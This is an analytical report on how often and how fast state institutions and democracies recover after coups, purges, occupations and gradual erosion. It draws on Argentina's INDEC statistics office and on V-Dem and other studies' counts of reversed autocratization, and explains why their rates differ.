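# How often and how fast institutions recover after political disruption

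## What counts as an institution, a disruption and a recovery

Coups, purges, wars and hostile governments break up the arrangements by which a state runs: its constitution, its courts and agencies, the people who work in them and the unwritten habits those people share. Some of these arrangements come back afterwards and some never do. Researchers in different fields count how often different parts of the state recover. Political scientists at V-Dem, a project that scores countries on their level of democracy, count countries that reverse a slide towards autocracy, while scholars of public administration follow single agencies from founding to abolition. The results matter to anyone whose plans depend on today's institutions, including people drafting rules for artificial intelligence. But the counts are hard to compare, because "institution", "disruption" and "recovery" each have several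 meanings. Argentina's statistics office shows how much those meanings can differ.

A military government created Argentina's National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) by law in 1968. In January 2007, after annual inflation had passed 12%, the elected government of Néstor Kirchner took direct control of the office and fired the people who computed the consumer price index (Cavallo 2013, *Online and Official Price Indexes*). Todesca (2017), who became INDEC's director after the next change of party in government, adds that many other technicians lost their jobs or had to change posts, and that the distortions spread from prices to GDP, employment and trade. Throughout this period the 1968 law stayed in force, and INDEC kept its name and legal duties and continued to publish a price index.

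Argentina's official price index was wrong by a wide margin. Between October 2007 and March 2011, Cavallo's software recorded the daily online prices of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries, and Cavallo combined them using each country's official weights where possible. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the result tracked official inflation closely (in Chile, an average of 3.00% a year online against 3.19% officially). In Argentina, the online average was 20.14% and the official one 8.38%. A single supermarket chain is weak evidence for a national figure, but a second, very different Argentine retailer gave similar results, and the method had worked in the other four countries.

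A new government took office in December 2015 and set about repairing INDEC. Whether INDEC recovered depends on the definition. Its legal existence had never lapsed, so in that sense it had nothing to recover from. Its figures regained their credibility within a year. The purged staff are harder to classify. Graciela Bevacqua, whom an earlier government had fired in 2007, came back as technical director in December 2015, but LatinNews reported that she was out again by 16 February 2016.

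### Rules, norms and organisations

*Economic Performance Through Time* (North, 1994) defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These can be formal, such as constitutions and laws, or informal, such as conventions and codes of conduct, and how people enforce them matters as much as what they are. North distinguishes institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as parties, firms and regulators, which are the players. By this definition, the 1968 statute is an institution and INDEC is an organisation that operates under it. People call both institutions in everyday speech and in much writing about institutional decline, which is harmless as long as they remember that a rule and an organisation can fail separately.

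An agency is an organisation that the state sets up with its own task, budget and staff. The civil service consists of the appointed officials who staff these agencies and are supposed to stay when governments change. A holdover is an official whom the old government appointed and who keeps the post after that government loses power.

*Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky 2003) defines formal institutions as rules that are openly codified, through channels that people accept as official. Informal institutions are shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create and enforce outside those channels. The paper rejects counting everything that belongs to the state as formal, because state bodies have many unwritten rules of their own. Regular behavior counts as an informal institution only if it follows such a rule. Diners take off their coats in a restaurant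 because they are warm, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church breaks a rule and can expect disapproval. A norm, in this sense, is an unwritten rule that officials follow because they expect others to follow it.

An unwritten rule can override a written one, as it did in Argentina's Supreme Court. The constitution guaranteed the justices tenure, but Helmke found that they responded more regularly to a contrary unwritten rule, the shared expectation that an incoming government would stack the court, so predictions based on the constitution alone would have been wrong.

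Argentina may have had a norm that ministers did not interfere with the price index. *The case of INDEC of Argentina* (Muñoz, 2018), written by an official of the statistics agency, describes high professionalism and technical accuracy there until 2007, which would fit such a norm. But a norm is hard to tell from a habit until somebody breaks it, and the director whom the government installed in August 2007 stayed until 2014. North argued more broadly that formal rules can change overnight while norms usually change only gradually. If so, a new government can restore a statute in its first week and still wait years for officials to trust it.

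### Kinds of disruption

Coups have the tightest definition. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide list of them, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because President Frondizi stayed in office, Powell and Thyne (2011) left out a 1959 episode in which the Argentine military forced his cabinet to resign. The definition also excludes executive coups, in which an elected leader seizes powers that the constitution gives to others, because nobody is trying to remove the executive. The political scientist Bermeo treated executive coups separately in *On Democratic Backsliding* and found that both kinds had become rarer after the Cold War. Soldiers have since taken power in Mali, Niger, Gabon and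 several other African states.

In a foreign occupation, another state's army controls the territory and governs it directly or through officials it chooses. An occupation differs from other disruptions in that the old government sometimes survives abroad. Norway's government spent most of the Second World War in London and went home in 1945. In a revolution, a mass movement overthrows the government to replace the whole order. Returns to the old order are harder to count after a revolution because a later restoration seldom undoes every change. When the Bourbon kings regained the French throne in 1814, they kept Napoleon's civil code.

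A purge is the removal of many officials on political grounds in a short time. It may follow a coup or a revolution, or happen without a change of regime, as at INDEC, where an elected government purged one office while the rest of the state carried on. In gradual erosion, an elected government weakens courts, electoral bodies and the press in steps, many of them legal and none of them a break on its own. Autocratization is any substantial and sustained fall in a country's level of democracy. Democratic breakdown is the point at which a declining democracy becomes an autocracy. If substantial democratization follows within five years of the decline, V-Dem calls the two together a turnaround, or in its later work a U-turn.

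These differences affect any measurement of recovery speed. A coup has a date, and an occupation usually does too, but erosion has no start date until a researcher picks a threshold. A lower threshold sets an earlier start date, which makes the same recovery look slower. It also includes milder cases, which may well recover more often.

### Four meanings of recovery

The simplest test of recovery is whether the legal form has returned, with the law back in force or the agency's name and powers restored. Official gazettes record these changes, so researchers can count them across many countries and decades. The opposite event is agency termination, the end of a government body by abolition, merger or loss of its functions, although studies differ on exactly what qualifies. A count of legal forms would show no disruption or recovery at INDEC, because the office existed in 2006, 2010 and 2016.

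Performance depends on capacity, an organisation's ability to do its work, and has to be judged against an outside standard. INDEC had two such standards, Cavallo's index and the International Monetary Fund's requirement that members supply accurate data. The Fund found Argentina in breach in July 2011 and formally censured it in February 2013. *Lies, damned lies, and statistics* (Stauffer, 2016) reports that many analysts called INDEC's June 2016 price report the first reliable one in nearly a decade, but it also describes outdated surveys and disgruntled employees. Muñoz dated the complete return of official statistics to September 2016, and the IMF (2016) lifted its censure on 9 November. The Fund's date deserves the most weight, since Muñoz was describing his own employer's success. Even with an agreed end date, the speed of recovery depends on the start date. The Fund's decision came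 eleven months after the change of government but almost ten years after the purge.

A durable recovery is a return to the earlier level that holds for at least five years, and INDEC's figures seem to pass that test. On 2 February 2026, however, its director Marco Lavagna resigned, eight days before the office was due to launch an updated price index. The government postponed the update "until the disinflation process is consolidated", MercoPress (2026) reported, leaving in use a basket of goods with weights from 2004. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called this renewed interference. *Lies, damned lies and statistics* (2026), a column in the Buenos Aires Times, agreed that it was political interference but considered it trivial compared with the falsification after 2007, and put the reported gap between the old and new methods at 0.1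 percentage points for January. The update had still not happened by early December, when the poverty researcher Agustín Salvia, a prominent critic, complained in La Arena's *Agustín Salvia* (2026) that INDEC has no autonomy, though he declined to dismiss its work as a whole. The dispute is therefore about old weights and a minister's control of the timetable, not invented prices. Whether it counts as a relapse depends on whether the earlier level is defined by accurate figures or by freedom from ministers.

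Finally, another body may take over a function while the original institution stays broken. MercoPress (2012) reported that Argentina's domestic trade secretary had threatened private forecasters with fines and prison for publishing their own inflation estimates, so opposition lawmakers began publishing them as a "Congressional index". The October 2012 edition drew on nine private firms. It put twelve-month inflation at 24.62%, according to *Congress index inflation in Argentina climbs 1.82% in October* (MercoPress, 2012). Cavallo's online index, Inflación Verdadera, ran from 2007 until February 2018, outlasting the crisis by more than a year. These substitutes kept independent inflation estimates available but could not run a census or a household survey, and a study that followed only INDEC would miss them.

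None of the four meanings implies that the return is a good thing. North warned that formal rules often serve the people who had the bargaining power to write them. Helmke and Levitsky count some forms of corruption and vote-buying as informal institutions, and the Argentine habit of stacking the Supreme Court was also a norm. If reformers suppressed it for a decade and a later government revived it, a careful count would record it as a norm that came back. INDEC presents a milder version of the problem, because a government could seize the office as it stood in 2006 within weeks, and a perfect restoration would bring back that weakness too. The rates that researchers report therefore count returns whether or not they were welcome.

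### Counting recoveries

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, and the reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster chooses to compare with the current one. Unfinished cases complicate both. In an invented example, ten agencies each suffer a purge, and we want to know how many regain their earlier performance within five years. Four recover in that time, one in the first year, two in the second and one in the fourth. Three go the full five years without recovering. The last three were purged recently and have gone one, two and three years without recovering when the data stop. These three are censored cases, meaning that they are still under way at that point and their outcomes are unknown.

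Excluding the censored cases gives a base rate of four out of seven, or 57%, and counting them as failures gives four out of ten, or 40%. Excluding an agency ignores the fact that it went, say, two years without recovering, while counting it as a failure assumes that it never will. For example, it would have been wrong to count INDEC as a permanent failure in 2012, because it recovered four years later.

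The usual remedy is to use a yearly hazard rate, which here is the chance that an agency's broken state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

| Year after the purge | Agencies still broken and under observation | Recoveries that year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The numbers in the second column fall as agencies recover and as the records of the censored ones run out. Each censored agency counts in every year for which it has a record. The chance of remaining broken for all five years is the product of the yearly chances, 0.90 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 51%, so the estimated rate of recovery within five years is about 49%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It assumes that censored agencies are as likely to recover as the others were at the same stage, which would be false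 if, for example, recent purges had been harsher.

Careless counting distorts estimates of recovery speed even more. By the estimate above, slightly more than half of all the agencies are still broken after five years, so the typical wait for recovery is longer than five years. A report might instead give the average for only the four agencies that recovered, which is 2.25 years.

The choice of reference class can change the answer as much as the arithmetic does. Suppose the three agencies that never recovered all worked under a government that never lost power. A forecaster who wants to know what happens after a hostile government leaves should exclude them, which raises the minimum recovery rate from four in ten to four in seven. A stricter definition of recovery has the opposite effect. If only durable recoveries count, an agency must perform well for five more years after regaining its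 old level, so one that regained it three years before the data end becomes a censored case again.

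## How often countries reverse a slide towards autocracy

The largest count of recoveries covers whole countries and comes from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2024). Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues searched V-Dem's scores for every case between 1900 and 2022 in which a sustained fall in democracy soon gave way to a sustained rise. They found 98, which is 48% of all the declines that had finished by 2022, and called the rate unexpectedly high. The rate depends on several thresholds, a five-year deadline and a very mixed set of countries.

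### How V-Dem dates a decline and a recovery

The scores come from V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of democracy: officials chosen in free and fair elections, votes for all adults, freedom of speech and association, and sources of information other than the government. Much of the index relies on the judgement of country experts. In 2019 Denmark scored 0.90 and Saudi Arabia 0.02.

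*Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules for turning these yearly scores into episodes. A decline starts when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode only if the total drop reaches 0.10 before the decline ends. The low threshold catches the beginning of a slide, and the higher one excludes small movements that might be noise in the experts' answers.

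A decline ends when the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, when it rises by a total of 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another drop of 0.01. V-Dem dates the end to the last year in which the score dropped. The same thresholds with the signs reversed define a recovery. Because an episode counts only if the total change is large enough, V-Dem can recognise a slow decline only in retrospect. Cambodia's score fell a little each year for a decade, and V-Dem added the country to its list of declining countries only with the data for 2025, giving 2015 as the start.

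Nord and colleagues added the requirement that a recovery's first year come within five years of the decline's last year for the two to count as one turnaround. They concede that five years is arbitrary, but they chose it because most countries hold at least one election in that time, which gives opponents of the government an opening, and because after a longer gap it becomes hard to argue that the recovery was a reaction to the decline.

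The last step compares the score before the decline with the score at the end of the recovery. If the two are within 0.10, the turnaround is U-shaped. If the country ends at least 0.10 higher, it is J-shaped, and if it ends at least 0.10 lower, it is L-shaped. V-Dem's later term "U-turn" covers all three shapes.

### Argentina's five turnarounds

Argentina is the only country that has had all three shapes. The scores below come from Nord and colleagues, except the starting level for 1943, which follows from the rule for a J shape.

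| Years | Score before | Lowest score | Score at the end | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1933 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 | L |
| 1943–1948 | 0.30 or less | 0.10 | 0.40 | J |
| 1950–1960 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.48 | U |
| 1962–1964 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 | U |
| 1966–1974 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.57 | U |

The last row shows how the rules apply. After the 1966 coup, Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10, far more than the required drop of 0.10, and it stopped falling in 1967. It then barely moved until 1972, when the military government began to relax its control. Juan Perón returned to the presidency through the 1973 election. The gap from 1967 to 1972 is exactly five years, so the recovery just qualifies. The final score was 0.05 higher than the starting score, so the shape is a U.

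Soldiers took power again in 1976 and, like the previous military government, gave way to elected civilians after about seven years, in 1983. But this government collapsed suddenly after its defeat in the Falklands War, without a gradual opening beforehand, so six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. V-Dem's rules therefore don't count this as a turnaround. As a result, the five recoveries counted for Argentina leave out its most important return to democracy, the one that has lasted, but include four in which democracy regained its old level and began to fall again within two years.

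### Half of all finished declines

The 98 turnarounds took place in 65 countries. Nord and colleagues compared them with the 204 declines that had ended by 2022, for a reversal rate of 48%. Another 40 declines were still under way, and counting all of them as failures lowers the rate to 40%.

The reversal rate seems to have risen, from 42% of declines before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) to 70% of completed declines since then (32 of 46). Nord and colleagues suggest this is because the Cold War propped up authoritarian rulers and more countries now have some experience of democratic institutions. Both explanations are plausible, but the increase is uncertain because 40 declines are unfinished. If all 40 belong to the later period, its final rate could be anywhere from 37% to 84%, a range that includes the earlier 42%.

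The rules for when a decline counts as finished probably also push the recent figure upwards. A rise of 0.03 in a single year ends a decline at once, whereas a decline that levels off into a stable autocracy ends only after about five years of little change. Recent declines therefore tend to count as finished sooner if the country recovers. This violates the usual assumption that censored cases, here the unfinished declines, are as likely to recover as the others. Nord and colleagues projected that about 28 of the 40 unfinished declines would reverse if the recent trend continued, but that projection comes from the upper part of an uncertain range.

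*When autocratization is reversed* (2025), the version published in the journal *Democratization*, has somewhat higher numbers. It covers 1900 to 2023 and counts 102 U-turns, or 52% of declines, rising to 73% for the last 30 years. In slides for a talk that November, Nord (2025) put the total number of declines at 198, lower than the earlier 204 even though the period was a year longer. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years with every release, so episodes near a threshold can appear or disappear. A difference of four points between versions is therefore about what to expect from revisions alone.

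Most turnarounds recover the lost ground. In the 2024 version, 68 were U-shaped (back to the old level), 23 J-shaped (above it) and 7 L-shaped (below it), so 93% ended at or above the old level. In the 2025 article, the figure is 90%. A country can count as back at its old level even if it finishes almost 0.10 below it, a tenth of the whole scale. Both percentages cover only countries that had already turned around.

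### How long the wait is

In an average turnaround, the score falls for 2.9 years, stays low for 2.4 and then rises for 3.7, about nine years in all. Counting the years at the low level, regaining the old score takes about twice as long as losing it did. Nord and colleagues think that a government can attack the courts, the press and parliament in quick succession, but that many bodies must act together to rebuild them. They also expect a short coup to do less lasting damage than a gradual dismantling, because the staff and their knowledge are still there when parliament and the courts reopen.

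Neither figure describes a country whose democracy is now in decline, because both exclude the 106 finished declines that had no recovery within the deadline. Under this method, the figure of 2.4 years spent at the bottom could not have exceeded five.

Nord and colleagues list the length of the low phase for each of the 98 cases, which is enough to work out yearly hazard rates.

| Year after the decline stopped | Declines not yet reversed | Recoveries that began | Hazard rate |
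|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 38 | 19% |
| 2 | 166 | 22 | 13% |
| 3 | 144 | 14 | 10% |
| 4 | 130 | 13 | 10% |
| 5 | 117 | 11 | 9% |

The chance of a recovery is highest immediately after the decline stops, then settles at roughly one in ten per year. It is still above zero in the fifth year, which suggests that the five-year deadline excludes a good many real recoveries. Examples are Argentina's return to democracy in 1983; Ghana's democratization, which began in 1992 after Jerry Rawlings seized power at the end of 1981; and Chile's return after General Pinochet's rule from 1973 to 1990. V-Dem records these as democratization unconnected with the earlier fall. The share of countries that ever become democratic again is therefore likely to be above 48%, with a wait much longer than five years. A four-year deadline would exclude the 11 recoveries in the bottom row and lower the rate to 43%.

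These hazard rates are measured from the moment a decline stops, which can only be identified afterward. A country whose score is still falling has lower odds of recovery than the table implies.

### Which countries are in the count

Of the 98 turnarounds, 54 began in countries that were already autocracies. Kuwait appears twice, once for 1976 to 1982 and once for the Iraqi invasion and its aftermath. Egypt counts as a U-shaped recovery because by 1964, under Nasser, its score had returned to within 0.10 of its 1952 level. These countries regained a low level of democracy, which V-Dem counts as a recovery but which may not be one under any other definition. In 48 of the 98 turnarounds, the country was an autocracy at the end.

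An L-shaped turnaround can involve little recovery of democracy, as in The Gambia. Soldiers overthrew the elected government there in 1994 and held a much less free presidential election two years later. The return of elections raised the country's score enough to count as a turnaround, although the coup leader, Yahya Jammeh, stayed in power until he lost an election in 2016.

The count also mixes several of the kinds of disruption described earlier. Seven turnarounds began between 1940 and 1942 in countries that Germany or Japan occupied, including Norway, and all seven ended at or above the old level. These countries recovered because foreign armies defeated the occupier, which has little bearing on a country whose own elected government is weakening its courts. Other cases followed a coup (Turkey in 1980), a state of emergency (India in the 1970s), or years of pressure from an elected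 leader (such as North Macedonia between 2005 and 2019). The 2025 article sorts U-turns by what reversed them: a ruler's manipulation, a democratic reaction, or intervention from abroad.

The rate is much lower for democratic backsliding alone, which Somer and McCoy (2026) define in *Alarm or Caution?* as gradual erosion under elected governments. They found that only four of the 25 countries that have gone through it since 1990 had reversed the decline. That is 16%, against 70% for nearly the same years in Nord and colleagues. The studies also differ in that Somer and McCoy count countries, including those where backsliding is unfinished, while Nord and colleagues count only finished episodes. Somer and McCoy's class is still the closer match for a forecast about an elected government that is eroding its own institutions, but with only 25 countries, two or three more recoveries would change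 the rate noticeably.

### Stopping a decline before and after breakdown

For countries that start as democracies, it matters a great deal whether the decline stops before democracy breaks down or reverses afterwards. Maerz and colleagues consider a democracy to have broken down if it stops holding multiparty elections. They also consider it to have broken down if it falls below their standard for free and fair elections and then either holds an election while below it or stays below it for five years. India fell below the standard in the 1970s but recovered before it met any of these conditions, so they classify it as a democracy that survived.

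V-Dem's Policy Brief 42, which Nord and Lindberg published in January 2025, uses the term "breakdown resilience" for democracies that stop a decline before breakdown and "bounce-back resilience" for those that recover after a breakdown. Its data include 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Only nine, or 11% of those with a known outcome, stopped before breakdown, and another 46% ended in breakdown and then reversed. Of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome, eight stopped before breakdown and 41 led to it.

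Most democracies that recovered had broken down first. Between breakdown and recovery, the government may imprison opponents and replace judges and officials, and a later rise in a country's democracy score does not show how many of them came back. The 11% is therefore the relevant share for a plan that needs courts or regulators to keep working throughout, while for a plan that can survive an interruption of several years, the relevant share is nearer to the two combined, about 57%.

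The 11% is uncertain. Maerz and colleagues, with data up to 2019, found that 19 of 84 democracies in decline (23%) escaped breakdown. The two counts use different releases of V-Dem's data, and there are so few cases that reclassifying a handful of countries can halve the rate. The percentages for recent decades are also hard to compare. In the brief, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns over the last 30 years, or 42% of all declines in democracies. Nord's slides from November 2025 also show 54%, beside 11% for declines stopped in time and 35% for stable autocracies. These add up to 100%, so the 54% in the slides seems to be a share of all declines. Either that share had risen from 42% or the slides used a different denominator.

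The brief also reports that no democracy that broke down during a decline of more than ten years has regained its former level, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Nord and Lindberg conclude that opponents need to act within about one electoral cycle. The ten-year finding fits the falling hazard rates, but there are few long declines. It also concerns the length of the slide rather than the dictatorship that follows. Chile's democracy, for example, collapsed very quickly in 1973 and came back after more than 16 years.

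### Whether the scores can be trusted

All of these rates rely on expert judgement, and Little and Meng (2023) questioned whether the experts have become too gloomy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, they collected indicators that need less interpretation. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* describes how they began with election results, such as how well governing parties do and whether the government changes, and went on to constraints on executives, media freedom and rights. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. One explanation they considered for the gap with expert ratings is that experts who constantly read about democracy in crisis give the country they know a lower score. Another is that leaders have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng concluded that the existing evidence did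 not justify the claim of major backsliding, but they did not claim to have shown that democracy was stable.

V-Dem researchers tested the first explanation by surveying 334 of their own experts, about a fifth of those who coded that year (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). They registered the analysis in advance. Of the experts surveyed, 88% believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. The influence could run in either direction, since people may generalise from the country they know best.

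To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues asked a random half of the experts about world trends first, so that they had global decline in mind when they rated their own country. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), these experts rated their country's recent trend at 0.31 on average and the others at 0.35, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The survey also asked about restaurants, to test whether pessimism would extend to something unrelated to politics, and it did. Experts asked about world trends first rated the trend in local restaurant quality at 0.63, against 0.71 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

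Marquardt and colleagues interpret the two results as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood. A sceptic could answer that the mood clearly did spread, and that the estimate for democracy is in the same direction and is compatible with an equally large effect. Answering one question first is also a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news. A further test, which compared the survey with the scores the experts had actually given, is more reassuring. Changes in the scores were more closely tied to the experts' views of their own country than to their views of the world. On the variables that make up V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the link was nearly twice as strong (0.16 against 0.09). Overall, the experiment makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one, and the people who ran it were defending their own measure. Little and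 Meng later wrote, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle the question.

The dispute affects recent recovery rates more than older ones. Experts' mood has little effect on how they score a coup that closes parliament, so the counts for most of the twentieth century are fairly reliable. Recent declines are often gradual, and some only just pass the 0.10 threshold. If experts' pessimism created some of these declines, their optimism after an election could equally create some of the recoveries, and the recent rate of 70% would partly reflect changes in expert opinion.

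The number of breakdowns also depends on the dataset. Maerz and colleagues checked their 65 democratic breakdowns against three other well-known measures. The closest match, a long-running index called Polity, recorded a breakdown in only 30 of those cases.

### The picture in 2026

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has broken down in 15 of those 28. The United States is new to the declining group, and after a single year its decline was the fourth largest of the 24 that followed a period of stability.

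V-Dem calls the other 20 declines bell-turns. In a bell-turn, a country becomes substantially more democratic and then starts to decline within five years of its last gains. Examples include Burkina Faso, Georgia and Indonesia. Fourteen of the 20 countries were democracies at some point during the episode, and only four still are. A country that has just completed a U-turn can also start another decline. Ecuador's U-turn ended in 2022, and by 2025 V-Dem had put the country back on its watchlist for decline.

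Ten U-turns are under way. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland stopped their declines before breakdown. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after it broke down, although Zambia has begun to slip again. Benin has not restored democracy since its breakdown, and Thailand was an autocracy throughout. Of the nine that began as democracies, five avoided breakdown, a far higher share than the historical 11%. But the list includes only countries that reversed their decline, so a fair comparison would also count democracies that started to decline in the same years and are still declining.

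Eleven declines dropped off V-Dem's list in the latest data, which allows a rough check on the recent rate of reversal. The *Democracy Report 2026* treats four of them, in Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea, as good news. Of these, only Mauritius already qualifies as a U-turn. Most of the rest levelled off at a lower score, and Sudan and Sierra Leone may return to the list. One year's departures are too few to overturn the 70% figure, but they don't support it.

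All these counts stop at the end of 2025, so they don't reflect Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, a month after the report came out. Hungary's decline was the steepest of the 24 that followed a period of stability.

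## How long restored democracy lasts, and why the counts disagree

V-Dem counts a turnaround once a country's score has risen far enough, even if soldiers seize power again two years later, as they did in Argentina in 1976. The 70% reversal rate that Nord and colleagues found for the period since the mid-1990s therefore does not measure how long the restored democracies lasted. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr checked the same list of turnarounds in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) and concluded that almost none of the recent recoveries had lasted.

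### Which recoveries held for five years

Bianchi and colleagues began with the 68 U-shaped turnarounds, those that ended within 0.10 of the old score. They set the threshold for democracy at 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index. In 36 of the turnarounds, the country scored below 0.5 both before and after, and in two more it started above 0.5 and finished below it. The other 30 ended in democracy. A recovery passed their test if the score then went five years without falling by more than 0.05.

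Of the turnarounds before 1994, 81.8% passed, almost certainly nine of 11. Since then 10.5% have passed, almost certainly two of 19. Those two were Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The essay's text gives 19 turnarounds before 1994 and 21 after, but those counts can't be right, because they add up to 40 instead of 30 and no whole number out of 19 makes 81.8%. Counts of 11 and 19 fit the total and both percentages, and 17 failures out of 19 matches the essay's failure rate of nearly 90%.

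Most of the early group can be identified from V-Dem's scores. Argentina's turnarounds of 1962–1964 and 1966–1974 ended at 0.51 and 0.57, and a coup followed each within two years, so Argentina alone would account for both early failures. Three of the nine successes are very probably Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, established democracies that recovered when German occupation ended. Without them, the early rate would be six of eight, or 75%. The recent turnarounds include Haiti, the Comoros and Guinea-Bissau, but no established democracies freed from occupation. Some of the fall from 82% to 10.5% therefore reflects which countries were recovering, rather than a change in how hard it is to sustain a recovery.

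### Recoveries too recent to judge

The recent rate is also affected by censoring. Five of the U-turns ended in 2022, the last year of the data: Ecuador, Lesotho, the Maldives, Moldova and Zambia. Bianchi and colleagues concede in a note that they cannot assess these five, but the rate comes to 10.5% only if all five count as failures. Another four had at most four years on record: Sri Lanka, whose turnaround ended in 2018, Guinea-Bissau and North Macedonia (2019) and Ukraine (2020). None of the nine could have passed a five-year test by 2022.

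Without the five that ended in 2022, the rate is two of 14, or 14%. If all nine belong to the group of 19, the rate without them is two of ten, or 20%. If they all went on to last, it would be 11 of 19, or 58%. With so few cases, the gap between 58% and 82% could easily be chance.

The top of that range is unrealistic, though. V-Dem has since put Ecuador on its watchlist for decline, Zambia has begun to slip, and Lesotho's score was still recovering in 2025. The list also contains clear relapses. North Macedonia finished one turnaround in 2004 and began its next decline in 2005. The same thing happened in Moldova (2011 and 2013), Nepal (2009 and 2012), Ukraine (2007 and 2010) and Niger (2005 and 2009). Each new decline reached V-Dem's threshold of 0.10, twice the fall that Bianchi and colleagues allow. Nepal's and Niger's first recoveries were J-shaped, so they are not among the 19. Relapse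 is common on any definition, but 10.5% probably understates how many recoveries last.

V-Dem's dating rules make the test harder to pass. When a one-year drop of 0.03 or more ends a recovery, the five-year period starts before that drop, so the drop alone accounts for more than half of the allowed decline of 0.05. The same rule applied to the early cases, so it lowers both rates but doesn't explain the difference between them.

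A limit of 0.05 also treats very different events alike. South Korea's turnaround of 2008–2017 is among the 30 because it began and ended well above 0.5, and it must count as a failure by 2022 because only Mali and Malawi passed. But President Yoon Suk-yeol did not declare martial law until December 2024, and parliament defeated the attempt within hours. Small changes in score may also reflect how experts rate a country. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* questions why V-Dem recorded a decline in Ukraine under a new government that held relatively free elections, tolerated varied media and arrested no opposition leaders.

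Malawi raises the opposite doubt. In 2019, its sixth year, it held a disputed presidential election. Judges annulled the result in 2020, and the opposition won the rerun. *Why Malawi’s Democracy Endures* (2024) credits the courts and civil society with stopping presidents from concentrating power and extending their terms. On that account, Malawi's institutions were working during the period when its score fell below the line.

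### How one study finds 70% and another 16%

Somer and McCoy studied only gradual erosion. They count a country if its score fell for at least five years in a row, by at least 0.1 in total and by no more than 0.084 in any year, which is the average yearly drop that coups have caused since 1990. The yearly limit excludes cases such as Pakistan after 1999 and Fiji after 2000, where soldiers or armed rebels overthrew the government and a return to elections later raised the score. Nord and colleagues count both cases.

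Of the 25 countries that qualify, four have regained their original score: Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka. Only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Czechia's voters have already returned to power Andrej Babiš, who governed during the earlier decline. Nine countries, including Mexico and Hungary, were still eroding when Somer and McCoy wrote in April 2026. Six, including Bolivia, Moldova and Serbia, began to recover and then slid again, which Somer and McCoy call an "arrested reversal". The other six, including Botswana and the Philippines, have only recently begun to recover.

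Four of the 25 cases, or 16%, have fully regained their old level. If recovery only means that the decline turned around at some point, the six that slid again and the six that have just begun to recover also count. That makes 16 of 25, or 64%, close to the 70% in Nord and colleagues.

Studies differ in which cases they include, what level of democracy counts as recovery, and how long it must last. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) gives a fourth count, covering only countries where a ruler who eroded democracy has since lost power.

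| Study | Cases in the pool | What counts as recovered | How long it must last | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | 46 finished declines since the mid-1990s, in democracies and autocracies | A rise of at least 0.10 that starts within five years | No minimum | 70% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 19 U-shaped turnarounds since 1994 that ended in democracy | Already recovered to within 0.10 of the old score | Five years without a fall of more than 0.05 | 10.5% |
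| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries with gradual erosion since 1990, nine of them still eroding | The original score or higher | No minimum, or five years | 16%, or 4% |
| Kaufman | 13 countries whose eroding ruler has left power | The original score or higher in 2024 | No minimum | 31% |

The 70% and the 10.5% are compatible because they are shares of different groups. Of the 46 finished declines, 32 turned around, and 27 of those turnarounds were U-shaped. If both studies divide the periods in the same way, 19 of the 27 (70%) ended in democracy, and two of those 19 (10.5%) lasted five years. Two of 46 is about 4%, the same as Somer and McCoy's one country in 25. The match is partly luck, since the two groups of countries differ and the nine recent cases could still raise the figure for the 46 declines.

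In Kaufman's data, the number of recovered countries depends on how close to its old score a country must get. The scores come from V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which Somer and McCoy also use. It combines V-Dem's electoral index with measures of individual rights and of the checks that courts and parliament place on the government. Kaufman's text refers to 13 countries, but the table has 12. Of these, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova were at or above their old scores in 2024. North Macedonia was 0.01 short and the Philippines 0.04 short. Under V-Dem's rule that a country has recovered if it ends within 0.10 of its old score, both would count, making six of 12 instead of four.

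The count also depends on the year a study ends. Moldova's score was 0.44 before its decline, 0.56 in 2011, 0.39 in 2018 and 0.52 in 2024, so it had recovered in 2011 and 2024 but not in 2018. South Korea's score returned to its old level after President Park Geun-hye's removal in 2017 (0.80, against 0.79 a decade earlier), then fell to about 0.6 in 2024. A study ending in 2018 would have counted South Korea as recovered but not Moldova.

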